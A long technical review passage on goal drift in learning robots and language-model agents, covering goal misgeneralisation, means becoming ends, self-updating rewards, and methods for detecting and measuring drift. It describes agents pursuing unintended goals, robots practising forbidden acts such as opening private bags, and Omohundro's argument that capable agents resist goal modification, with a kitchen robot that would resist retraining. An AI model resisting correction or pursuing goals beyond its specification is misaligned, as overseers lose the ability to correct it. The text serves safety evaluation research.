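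Curiosity can also help with assigned tasks. If a robot arm earns a reward only for lifting an object, random movements will almost never produce a lift, so it has nothing to learn from. A bonus for unfamiliar states makes it explore until it finds the reward. Baldassarre notes that this bonus tends not to affect the behaviour the robot finally learns, because it fades as states become familiar. This advantage applies to exploration for an assigned task, however, and a robot that stores its own goals keeps them after the bonus has gone.

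Recent results also support using curiosity with assigned tasks. *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), from OIST, a graduate university in Okinawa, compares robots learning to follow instructions such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Those rewarded for satisfying their curiosity learned significantly faster, especially on tasks that involved pushing objects. OIST does not specify whether the robots were physical, though the 60,000 rounds of training suggest a simulation. People chose the tasks, so the result provides little evidence about the value of what a robot learns when it chooses for itself.

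Baldassarre and colleagues, who developed the purpose framework, accept that curiosity produces useful skills but doubt that the usual experiments show how it will work in a home. A simple laboratory offers little to learn, so what the robot learns will probably match a later request. If a laboratory has five objects and later tasks involve four of them, a robot that practises with objects at random spends 80% of its effort usefully. In a home with 200 movable objects, where the family needs help with 20, the figure is 10%. The robot may also practise things it shouldn't do, and their examples include searching a personal bag and entering a forbidden room.

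One response is to let a robot's missions steer its exploration. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) tests this on a simulated arm surrounded by relevant and distracting objects. According to ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots*, a European project that ran from October 2022 to September 2026 aimed to demonstrate purposeful learning in food and farming, education and entertainment, and industry and retail.

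Researchers often test whether free exploration was useful in two phases. In the first, the robot explores and learns without assigned tasks. In the second, it attempts tasks drawn at random from those a user might set, and its score is its average performance across them. The REAL robotics competition applied this test to a simulated arm with a camera and gripper.

Like any measure of task success, this score would not show whether the robot had also learned to open bags. Fallas Hernández and colleagues present the benefits of their system as better discovery of goals and reuse of skills. These are improvements in the robot's learning, and they don't show how many of those goals a user would want.

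A maker could trace these interests by going through the robot's stored goals and marking each as used in an assigned task, unused or forbidden. For example, a kitchen robot might have stored 40 goals, of which six (15%) had been used in the family's tasks, 31 were unused and three (7.5%) were forbidden because they involved opening bags. The maker should also add up the practice time for each group, because the three forbidden goals could account for a third of the robot's spare hours. Some of the unused goals may become useful later, so the count is worth repeating after a few months.

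## Working out what objective has been learned and where it will lead

A vision-language-action model has no stored list of goals for its maker to inspect, so the maker has to infer its goals from what it does. If the kitchen robot opens bags every evening, this could be a fixed response to a bag on the worktop, or it could be a goal that the robot will find ways to achieve elsewhere. If it is a goal, keeping bags off the worktop would not solve the problem.

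### Telling a habit from an objective

If a tester ties the handles of a shopping bag in a knot, a robot with a habit makes its usual pull at the opening, fails and moves on, while a robot that pursues open bags tries something else, such as loosening the knot or tearing the side. The tester can also leave a bag on a chair in the hall, where the robot has never encountered one. If the robot goes over and opens that bag too, the worktop did not trigger the behaviour.

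These tests need a control for skill. A robot that leaves the knot alone may be unable to untie it, so the tester should first ask it to untie a knotted cloth.

Another test is to set up a worktop that the robot can clear faster by lifting the bag aside than by opening it, so that opening the bag loses some reward. If the robot lifts the bag aside, opening bags was only a means to a clear worktop. If it opens the bag anyway, that suggests it pursues open bags as an end. A habit can also lead the robot to lose reward, so this result means little unless the robot also finds new ways to open bags and opens them in new places.

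Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference between a habit and an objective as a calculation. They compare two explanations of a recorded path τ:

- pursuit of an objective: p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible objectives R
- a fixed rule: p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules d for choosing actions

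Here η is how plausible each objective or rule was beforehand. If p_agent is larger, an objective explains the path better.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal square. One policy kept going to the square where the goal had been during training, even after the goal moved. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was pursuing an objective, the same as for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, scored 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so a household robot's maker would have to rely on practical tests like those with the bags.

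### Four ways an objective can emerge

An objective that nobody specified can arise in at least four ways, apart from the curiosity that gives an open-ended learner its interests.

| Route | What happens | Example in the kitchen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation | The robot learns to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal in training | It empties the area left of the sink, whatever is there | Simulated game agents |
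| Intrinsification | A useful step becomes an end | It opens cupboards when it has nothing to put away | A simulated game agent, open to another explanation |
| Self-updating rewards | The learner changes the reward that trains it | It gives more and more weight to opening bags | A simulated population |
| Value systematisation | Reflection replaces several rules with a broader one | It opens any bag it considers not private | Argument only |

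This evidence shows that goal misgeneralisation and self-updating rewards can change what simulated agents pursue. None of it comes from a physical robot, and it gives no estimate of how often either would change a robot's goals in a home.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, and gave a reward of 10 for reaching it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result held across ten training runs with different random seeds.

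The agents could have learned to go to the wall or just to keep moving right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which supports the second explanation.

Such an outcome can happen when training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new places, and something else coincides with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. The agent is more likely to learn this substitute if it is easier to recognise than the goal or provides more frequent feedback. The reward in CoinRun was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

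The same conditions can arise in a home after delivery. Suppose a family always stacks its dirty dishes to the left of the sink, and the kitchen robot trains there for months. Clearing dirty dishes and emptying that area earn the same reward, and the location may be easier to learn. If the robot learns to empty the area, it will put a drawing that a child leaves there in the bin. This counts as goal drift because the robot learned the wrong goal after delivery.

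A little variety in training can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere in a level. But in a maze game with cheese as the reward, agents kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. A maker therefore can't assume that 2% is enough for another task.

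Further learning may also correct a wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning, without reward, in levels where the coin was in new places, and came to pursue the coin.

### A means that becomes an end

People are not born wanting money, but many come to want it even when they have nothing to buy. AI safety researchers call this change from a means to an end intrinsification, and expect that it could happen in learning machines too. If a robot usually opens cupboards before it successfully clears up, reinforcement learning may lead it to seek open cupboards in general.

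In principle, continued training should lower the value the robot assigns to opening cupboards once doing so stops leading to success. The tendency to open them is most likely to last if it remains useful most of the time, or if the robot rarely trains on cases where it is useless.

Langosco and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. In a maze with keys and chests, their agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test the ratio was reversed, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed its collected keys.

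This behaviour meets the cost test. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, fetching a useless key 20 steps away cuts the value of the next chest from 1 to 0.82. However, the agent may have pursued keys for their own sake from early in training, since collecting keys was easier than opening chests, in which case the keys were never just a means. To show that a means had become an end, a researcher would need checkpoints in which the agent first collected keys only when it needed them and later collected them regardless. Langosco and colleagues do not report such checkpoints.

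### Rewards that the agent updates

In most reinforcement learning, the reward function stays as people wrote it. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let a simulated population change its own reward function. The animals, called Ents, ate plants, reproduced and picked up coins, which gave them no benefit. Each Ent's reward was a weighted sum of what it had eaten, its offspring, its pain, and its gains in coins and three other things Ents could exchange. Coins and food both started with a weight of 0.3.

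When an Ent gave birth, the program compared the reward it had collected from each source with the amount expected at its age. The update for source i was:

- θᵢ increases by βᵢ if Aᵢ > Eᵢ
- θᵢ decreases by βᵢ if Aᵢ < Eᵢ

Here θᵢ is the weight passed to the offspring, Aᵢ is the reward collected, Eᵢ is the expected reward and βᵢ is a fixed step. The program adjusted the expectation in the same direction. The weight on pain was the only weight that never changed.

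Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins until collecting them took so much time that Ents starved or failed to reproduce. With a fixed reward function, all 20 populations died out, even though the Ents kept learning. With self-updating rewards, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast increase in coins and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. In the survivors, the weight on coins fell to about 0.04 or 0.03. Ents that collected fewer coins had more offspring, and those offspring inherited a lower weight on coins.

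So the method was good for survival, but it removed most of a preference the designer had built in. In another experiment, coins gave Ents energy and made them more likely to reproduce. The weight on coins rose to its maximum of 1, while the weight on food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 when the benefit was strong and to 0.04 when it was weak. If eating had been the assigned task, the drop in the food weight would have been severe goal drift.

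An Ent differs a good deal from a household robot. Its reward weights stayed the same throughout its life and changed only in its offspring, by a rule that Bailey wrote. But he suggests that machines without offspring could periodically replace themselves with updated versions. A kitchen robot that did this might raise its weight on opening bags whenever bags brought more reward than expected, and so open more of them. The updating process's measure of success would then matter as much as the original reward.

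Bailey also warns that reading the final weights may not reveal what purpose they serve. For example, a population might come to value food above everything else, and the extra eating might help it survive mainly by crowding out a rival species that competes for space. An inspector who saw only the weight on food would miss this.

### Reflection that reorganises values

A robot directed by a language model can also reason about its rules in words. Richard Ngo calls it value systematisation when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

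*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about language-model agents, argues that several things could prompt an agent to reflect on its values. Its goals may conflict, so that it has to rank them. It may face a situation in which nobody has said what they want. Its picture of the world may change in a way that makes an old value hard to apply. Its developers may also encourage it to examine its values, hoping to make those values more robust. An agent with a lasting memory can store its conclusion and act on it in later tasks, and a shared memory can pass it to other agents.

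Suppose the kitchen robot concludes that "do not open bags" and "do not enter the study" are both meant to protect privacy. This could improve its behaviour. For instance, it might leave a diary closed even though no rule mentions diaries. But it might also open a bag of groceries because it sees nothing private in them. The family may have made the rule about bags for another reason, such as keeping a child's allergy-safe food separate.

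The post acknowledges the objection that an agent can reflect on how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth achieving. It replies that planning includes deciding whether to pursue subgoals, so a capable agent will already be used to questioning goals. That makes reflection on the main goal possible but does not show that it will happen. The self-modifying assistants that Das and colleagues tested did write broad rules that overrode older safety rules, but the cause was often careless wording, so this is weak evidence that the assistants reflected on their values.

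### Whether a capable agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) makes the well-known argument that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, which implies that capable agents should resist goal drift. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, and a future self with different goals would usually do less to achieve the current ones.

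Omohundro's 2013 Self-Aware Systems post *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* gives the example of a chess robot that somebody wants to change so that it also values checkers. Suppose the robot plays 100 games of chess a week and would play only 50 after the change. It judges the change by its present goal, so it resists losing 50 games a week. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as when the alternative is being shut down. The robot would then accept the change, because it would still play 50 games a week instead of none.

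The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's goals are definite and consistent enough to rank possible futures.
- It can predict that a round of learning would change those goals, and what it would do afterwards.
- Its present goals concern what happens after the change as well as before it.
- It has some way to prevent the change.

The fleet-trained robots of 2026 do not appear to meet these assumptions. Their training rewards or copies successful attempts at a task, which does not obviously encourage a policy to predict its own retraining, and in the published designs the policy cannot control when it receives new weights. This judgement is based on the designs, because none of the experiments on those fleets tested for resistance to change.

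A robot whose language model writes its own memories or instructions comes closer, because it can describe its goals and influence what it will read later. Even so, the assistants in the experiments by Das and colleagues became less safe overall when they could modify themselves. Either they did not protect their safety rules, or those rules were not among the goals they would have protected.

Omohundro's argument also leaves room for goals to change before they settle. He expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, and conflicting goals could change a good deal in the process. An agent's protection of its goals would also not help if the goal were already wrong. A kitchen robot that had come to value empty worktops for their own sake would have reason to resist retraining meant to correct that goal.

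### Predicting goals from an agent's training history

If present robots do not protect their goals, their makers need to know what goals a sequence of training tasks will produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young tested how well they could predict this for simulated agents in small mazes. An agent received a reward for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession, for three million steps per object. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

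Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 298 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some objects with colours or shapes that had never been goals, and ran each pair 100 times. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

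Early goals often survived later training. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

To predict these effects, Brown and Young simulate how training changes a short list of numbers, w, that represents what the agent values:

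P(reach) = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ), with v = φ · Sw

P(reach) is the probability that the agent goes to an object when that object is the only one in the maze, and v is the object's value to the agent. The list φ records the object's colour and shape. The matrix S represents how readily the agent learns each feature and how learning about one feature affects the agent's response to others. Simulated training on an object raises its value towards a fixed level.

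A simplified example with invented numbers shows how earlier training affects what an agent later learns to value. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, which all start at 0, and training raises the goal's value to 2 by changing both equally. An agent trained only on red crosses ends up valuing red at 1 and crosses at 1. An agent trained first on red diamonds values red and diamonds at 1 each, so a red cross is already worth 1 when training on red crosses begins. That training adds only 0.5 to each feature, leaving red at 1.5 and crosses at 0.5. Diamonds stay at 1 because the later training doesn't affect them.

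The full method uses 57 fitted numbers in total for all the agents. The table compares its errors with those of simpler methods on agents left out of the fitting. An error of zero would mean that a method perfectly predicted how often each outcome occurred.

| Method | Random quarter of training histories held out | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
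|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method also correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of cases with a clear preference, but this was measured on the same agents used to fit the method. When Brown and Young counted only runs in which the agent reached an object, the figure dropped to 79.0%. The errors in the table are better evidence that the method can predict something new. They also show that predictions based only on the latest task are considerably worse, so a maker needs a record of everything the robot trained on.

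Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training, and trained each agent only once. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. That may not hold in a kitchen, where a knife can be harmless in a drawer but dangerous in a child's hand.

The features that matter most also differ between experiments. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 tests. A maker would need to fit such a method to its own robot before relying on it.

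### Looking for the objective inside the network

An objective would be easier to identify if researchers could read it directly from the network. They often look for such information with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict something from the network's internal signals.

In a preliminary experiment, a researcher tried this with an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent had about five million weights and had trained for a billion steps. Probes predicted its likely goals accurately from its internal signals, but probes that used only the agent's input from the game did just as well, so the first set had found no additional information about goals. Altering the internal signals along the directions the first set had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

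A probe of a kitchen robot's internal state might correctly predict 95% of the times the robot is about to open a bag. If a camera image of the gripper approaching the bag allows equally good predictions, the probe has not found an objective. An inspector should therefore train a comparison probe on the robot's sensor data alone, and give weight to the internal probe only where it predicts better.

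A negative result does not prove that a network contains no goals, because the researcher tested only certain candidate goals and linear probes can miss information stored in a more complex form. Brown and Young cite research on a maze-solving agent whose internal circuits did appear to represent what it was seeking.

The researcher then retrained copies of the Craftax agent on other rewards and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new objective. The researcher interprets the agent as having a set of reflexes tied to particular goals, with no sign of long-term planning. For an inspector, the result means a very small change in a robot's weights can come with a large change in what it pursues.

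Different parts of a network can also point to different objectives. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. In the levels with the passable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, yet the agent went through it. Someone who read only the estimate would have concluded that the agent's objective was to reach the wall, and would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

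## Measuring how far behaviour has moved from the specification

A robot's maker has to test its behaviour to show that it still meets its specification, because probes of the network and predictions from its training history are not reliable enough on their own. The tests should compare the current robot with an earlier version in the same situations, with enough trials to rule out chance.

### The baseline

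The baseline for comparison should be the robot as delivered to the customer, including its checkpoint, memory, stored goals and priorities at the time. Comparing each month's robot with the previous month's can hide slow drift. If the violation rate starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point a month, it reaches 7% after a year, but no single monthly comparison is likely to detect the increase.

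The test situations must stay the same, and in some of them breaking a constraint should help the robot do its task. For the kitchen robot, a tester could place a closed bag where opening it is the quickest way to finish, or leave a dirty plate in view through the open study door. Learning should be off during the tests, and the recordings should stay out of the training data. Otherwise the robot could learn to pass these tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

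Identical robots also behave differently from one run to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 established testing practices and found that software agents weaken the assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials give consistent results. The paper suggests measuring an agent's normal variation by running the same task repeatedly with the model, configuration, tools and starting memory unchanged. A difference in behaviour is evidence of drift only if it is larger than this variation.

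The maker should repeat the tests after every update to the weights and after any unusual feedback. A robot that learns only through its memory also needs tests on a regular schedule, perhaps once a month.

### Four measures of change

| Measure | Formula | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in violation rate | kₜ/nₜ − k₀/n₀ | A stated constraint that the robot breaks more often | Unstated constraints, and temptations absent from the test |
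| Action divergence | Average of JSD(π₀(o), πₜ(o)) over test scenes o | Any change in how the robot responds to the same scene | Whether the change matters to anyone |
| Unassigned time | hᵤ/h | New interests | Unwanted behaviour during assigned tasks |
| Reward distance | d(R_spec, R_inferred) | A change in which outcomes the robot favours | Anything the inferred reward gets wrong |

The subscript 0 means at delivery and t means now. The robot broke a constraint in k of n trials and spent hᵤ of its h operating hours on activities nobody assigned. The share of unassigned hours needs a breakdown by activity, because it could stay at 20% while the robot switches from drawer handles to shopping bags.

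JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q through their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The distance between the action distributions of the delivered and current checkpoints is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. An engineer can estimate it without moving a robot by giving both checkpoints the same recorded camera images and comparing the movements they output. But recordings from the delivered robot contain only the scenes it encountered, and the current robot's actions may lead it into others.

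Action divergence can be a poor guide to goal drift. Suppose the kitchen robot used its left hand for 5% of plates when it was delivered and now uses it for 95%. If every test scene involves a plate, the average divergence is 0.71. The robot still puts the same plates in the same rack and opens no more bags than before, so this large change in its actions doesn't reflect a change in its goals.

Suppose instead that the robot handles plates exactly as it did at delivery, but opens a bag that is in its way 30% of the time, up from 1%. The divergence in scenes with a bag in the way is 0.14. If these scenes make up 2% of the test set, the average divergence is only 0.003, about 250 times smaller than for the harmless change of hands. An engineer should therefore report the divergence separately for each type of scene and use it to decide what to examine, but use the violation rate to judge whether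 the behaviour is acceptable.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a maker wants to claim with 95% confidence that a robot breaks a constraint in fewer than 1% of tasks. A robot that breaks it in exactly 1% of tasks has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of completing n trials without a violation. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the maker needs 299 trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the maker needs 473 trials in total, provided it planned for that possibility before testing.

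A good robot can easily fail this test. One with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 clean trials, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The kitchen robot, at 1% on delivery, would almost certainly fail on its first day. What its maker needs to know is whether the rate has risen, which takes more trials:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

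Here n is the number of trials for each checkpoint, p₀ is the rate at delivery and p₁ is the higher rate the test should detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁.

| Violation rate at delivery | Rate to detect | Trials per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,315 |
| 1% | 3% | about 765 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 10% (temptations only) | 30% | about 59 |

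The last row shows how many fewer trials a maker needs if it tests only tasks that contain a temptation. In this example, a bag is in the way in one task out of ten, and the robot opens bags only in those tasks. A rate of 1% across all tasks is therefore a rate of 10% across the tasks with a temptation, and 3% becomes 30%. Testing only those tasks reduces the number of trials from 765 to 59. To convert the result back to a rate for all tasks in a household, the maker has to know how often bags get in the way there.

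These calculations assume independent trials. Ten attempts at the same scene provide less information than one attempt at each of ten scenes, because a robot that leaves a particular bag closed once will probably do so again. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per scene and r is the correlation between them. With 30 scenes, ten attempts at each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. If none of them shows a violation, they support a claim that the violation rate is below about 3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

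Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm even if the robot never changes. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests solves this but raises the number of trials needed from 765 to about 1,340.

### What the trials cost, and what simulation can replace

Suppose a physical trial takes five minutes, including putting the dishes and bags back. The 300 clean trials then take 25 hours. Comparing two checkpoints with 765 trials each takes 127.5 hours, or about 16 eight-hour days, and at $40 an hour the labour alone costs $5,100. Sixteen robots could finish in a day, but people would still have to reset the same number of scenes. Testing only temptations takes about ten hours.

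Simulation is most useful for finding scenes worth testing physically. A maker can try thousands of positions for a bag overnight, then use a real kitchen to test the ones that led to violations. The maker can also simulate tests that would be dangerous with a real robot, such as whether the robot keeps away from a child on the floor. But a simulator may misrepresent how a plastic bag crumples or how glare affects the camera, so simulated trials alone can't support a claim about a physical robot.

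The maker can also combine the two kinds of trial by running every physical scene in simulation as well, then adding many scenes in simulation only. If simulated and physical outcomes correlate at r, the number of physical trials needed for the same precision is multiplied by about 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 would reduce 765 physical trials to about 390. The maker has to measure this correlation again after major updates, because a simulator that predicted the delivered robot's behaviour well may not do so after the updates.

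### Distances between rewards

If the specification and the robot's apparent goal are both available as reward functions, the maker can compare them directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Neither does shaping, which adds intermediate rewards that cancel out over a task, such as points for carrying a plate towards the dishwasher that the robot loses if it carries the plate away again.

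EPIC, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, ignores these differences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced it as a comparison that requires no policy training. The first step removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The robot moves from state s to s′ by action a, γ is the discount on later rewards, and E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

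In a simplified example without shaping, the specified reward is 1 for a clear worktop, minus 2 if the robot opens a bag. The inferred reward is also 1 for a clear worktop, but has no penalty for opening a bag. If a clear worktop and an open bag each occur in half the sample, independently of each other, the distance between the rewards is 0.53. If a bag is open in only 2% of the sample, the distance drops to 0.25, although neither reward has changed. Anyone who reports such a distance should therefore also report the sample, and include plenty of cases in which each constraint matters.

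*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also points out that the random draws include transitions unlike anything in a learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate. Some may be physically impossible, such as a plate passing through a closed dishwasher door. If two rewards give the same very large values to impossible transitions, those values dominate the correlation. The distance can then be close to 0 even if the rewards favour opposite behaviour in a real kitchen.

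*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee that a robot pursuing one reward will do nearly as well as possible by the other. EPIC does come with a limit on the loss, but the limit grows with the size of the reward numbers, including those for impossible transitions. STARC's alternative first uses the probabilities of real transitions to remove everything that makes no difference to how policies rank:

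d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

Here c is that adjustment, n measures the size of the result, so that dividing by it removes differences of scale, and m is an ordinary distance. A small value does carry the guarantee. However, the maker needs an accurate model of how the kitchen responds to each action, which is realistic for a small simulation but hardly for a home.

In experiments, EPIC's distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments. EPIC is most useful for robots that have an explicit reward, such as the learned scoring models described earlier. For a vision-language-action model, someone must first infer the reward from behaviour, and several rewards usually fit. For example, the CoinRun agents acted the same way in training whether they sought the coin or simply ran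 right. For a robot without an explicit reward, counting the goal states it shares with its specification is more practical.

### Drift scores for agents that trade stocks

The most detailed measurements of goal drift come from language-model agents without bodies. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and it could not do both with the stocks available. For 30 simulated quarters, it received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The models' weights did not change, so any drift came from the text accumulated in their context.

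The score for drift through actions is φ_b − φ_e, where φ is the share of the budget the agent invested in line with its goal, b is a baseline run without pressure, and e is the run being evaluated. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents to pursue their goal and completely ignore the other goal significantly reduced drift in all four models.

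The high scores probably overstate the effect of the pressure. All the baseline runs used the more forceful instructions, so part of the difference may come from the wording. Arike and colleagues also set negative scores to zero before averaging, which turns random variation into apparent drift. If an agent's share varied around its baseline with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be 0.04 even with no drift. A robot's maker should keep the negative values in the average.

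In another experiment, the agents had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 quarters as a temporary step, then notice that the fund had reached its target and switch to cutting emissions. Drift through inaction was scored as the excess share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks. This score was consistently higher than the score for drift through actions, because agents often bought the right new stocks without selling the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions in 240 runs, but the runs were not fully independent because each group of 20 continued from the same recorded history.

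To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they filled the history with nonsensical replies by the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

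In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a different score:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total

B_system is the money invested in line with the goal at time t, B_misaligned is the money invested against it, and B_total is the whole budget. An agent with no money invested scores 0.5. The earlier score added up investments over the whole run, but this one depends only on the current state, so an agent that corrects a mistake can return to 0.

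Over ten runs each, every newer model's drift stayed near 0 under pressure. Menon and colleagues then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. After a longer simulation with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal but failed to sell what they had inherited.

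Drift passed between agents much less in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first. The drift score was the share of possible ordering errors that appeared in the queue. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues ran this test five times per model. Even ten runs without drift are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the results are better evidence that agents can inherit drift than that a particular model does not.

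The scores do not carry over to robots, because the agents faced two directly opposed goals and constant pressure, and a movement policy may have no written goal to reread. The experiment designs are more useful, especially for a robot whose language model plans from stored experience. A maker that installs a better planner but keeps the old memory is repeating the takeover experiment and should test the two together. The inaction score also has a counterpart in the home. If a family lets the kitchen robot store dishes in the study during repairs, a tester should check afterwards whether it stays out of the study and whether it has left dishes there that it was supposed to bring back before the permission ended.

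### A single index of drift

A single number would make these results easier to monitor. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a language model's current answer with its first one:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic part measures the change in meaning by the angle between numerical representations of the two texts. The distributional part measures how far a collection of recent answers has moved from the original collection. The structural part compares features such as length and lists, and the lexical part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to answers that people had labelled as drifted or not, and chose 0.44 as the threshold because it best separated the two groups.

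In a test of the index, Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and factual questions. The average index was 0.32 for code, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for factual questions, all below the threshold. Yet a separate check found 170 constraint violations in the factual answers, mostly fabrication or overconfidence, that the average index did not reveal.

An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose a robot's written plan changes from "leave the bag closed" to "leave the bag open". If the semantic and distributional scores are both 0.02, the lexical score is 0.03 and the structural score is 0, the index is 0.017. If the robot instead rewrites a harmless plan as a long numbered list, scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9, in the same order, give an index of 0.26. Like action divergence, the index depends more on the size of a change than on its importance.

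The calibration is also hard to assess because the paper gives its size as six tasks in one place and 18 in another, and the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a sound starting point, so the index cannot reveal a goal that was wrong from the beginning. Because the index analyses text and not movements, it could at most flag changes in a robot's written plans or lessons.

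### Telling adaptation from drift

None of these measures can show whether a change was welcome. Richard and colleagues conclude that current testing has no accepted criterion for separating goal drift from acceptable adaptation, and that proposed measures, including the Goal Drift Index, are at an early stage and not standardised. In one of their scenarios, a military planning system reorders its priorities. It might do so because of new intelligence or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the resulting priorities could be identical.

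A tester can sometimes distinguish goal drift from reasonable adaptation by removing the apparent reason for a change. If a kitchen robot stopped loading wine glasses because the rack was broken, it should start again once the rack is repaired. If it doesn't, the broken rack no longer explains the change, though the tester still has to check whether the robot has lost the skill.

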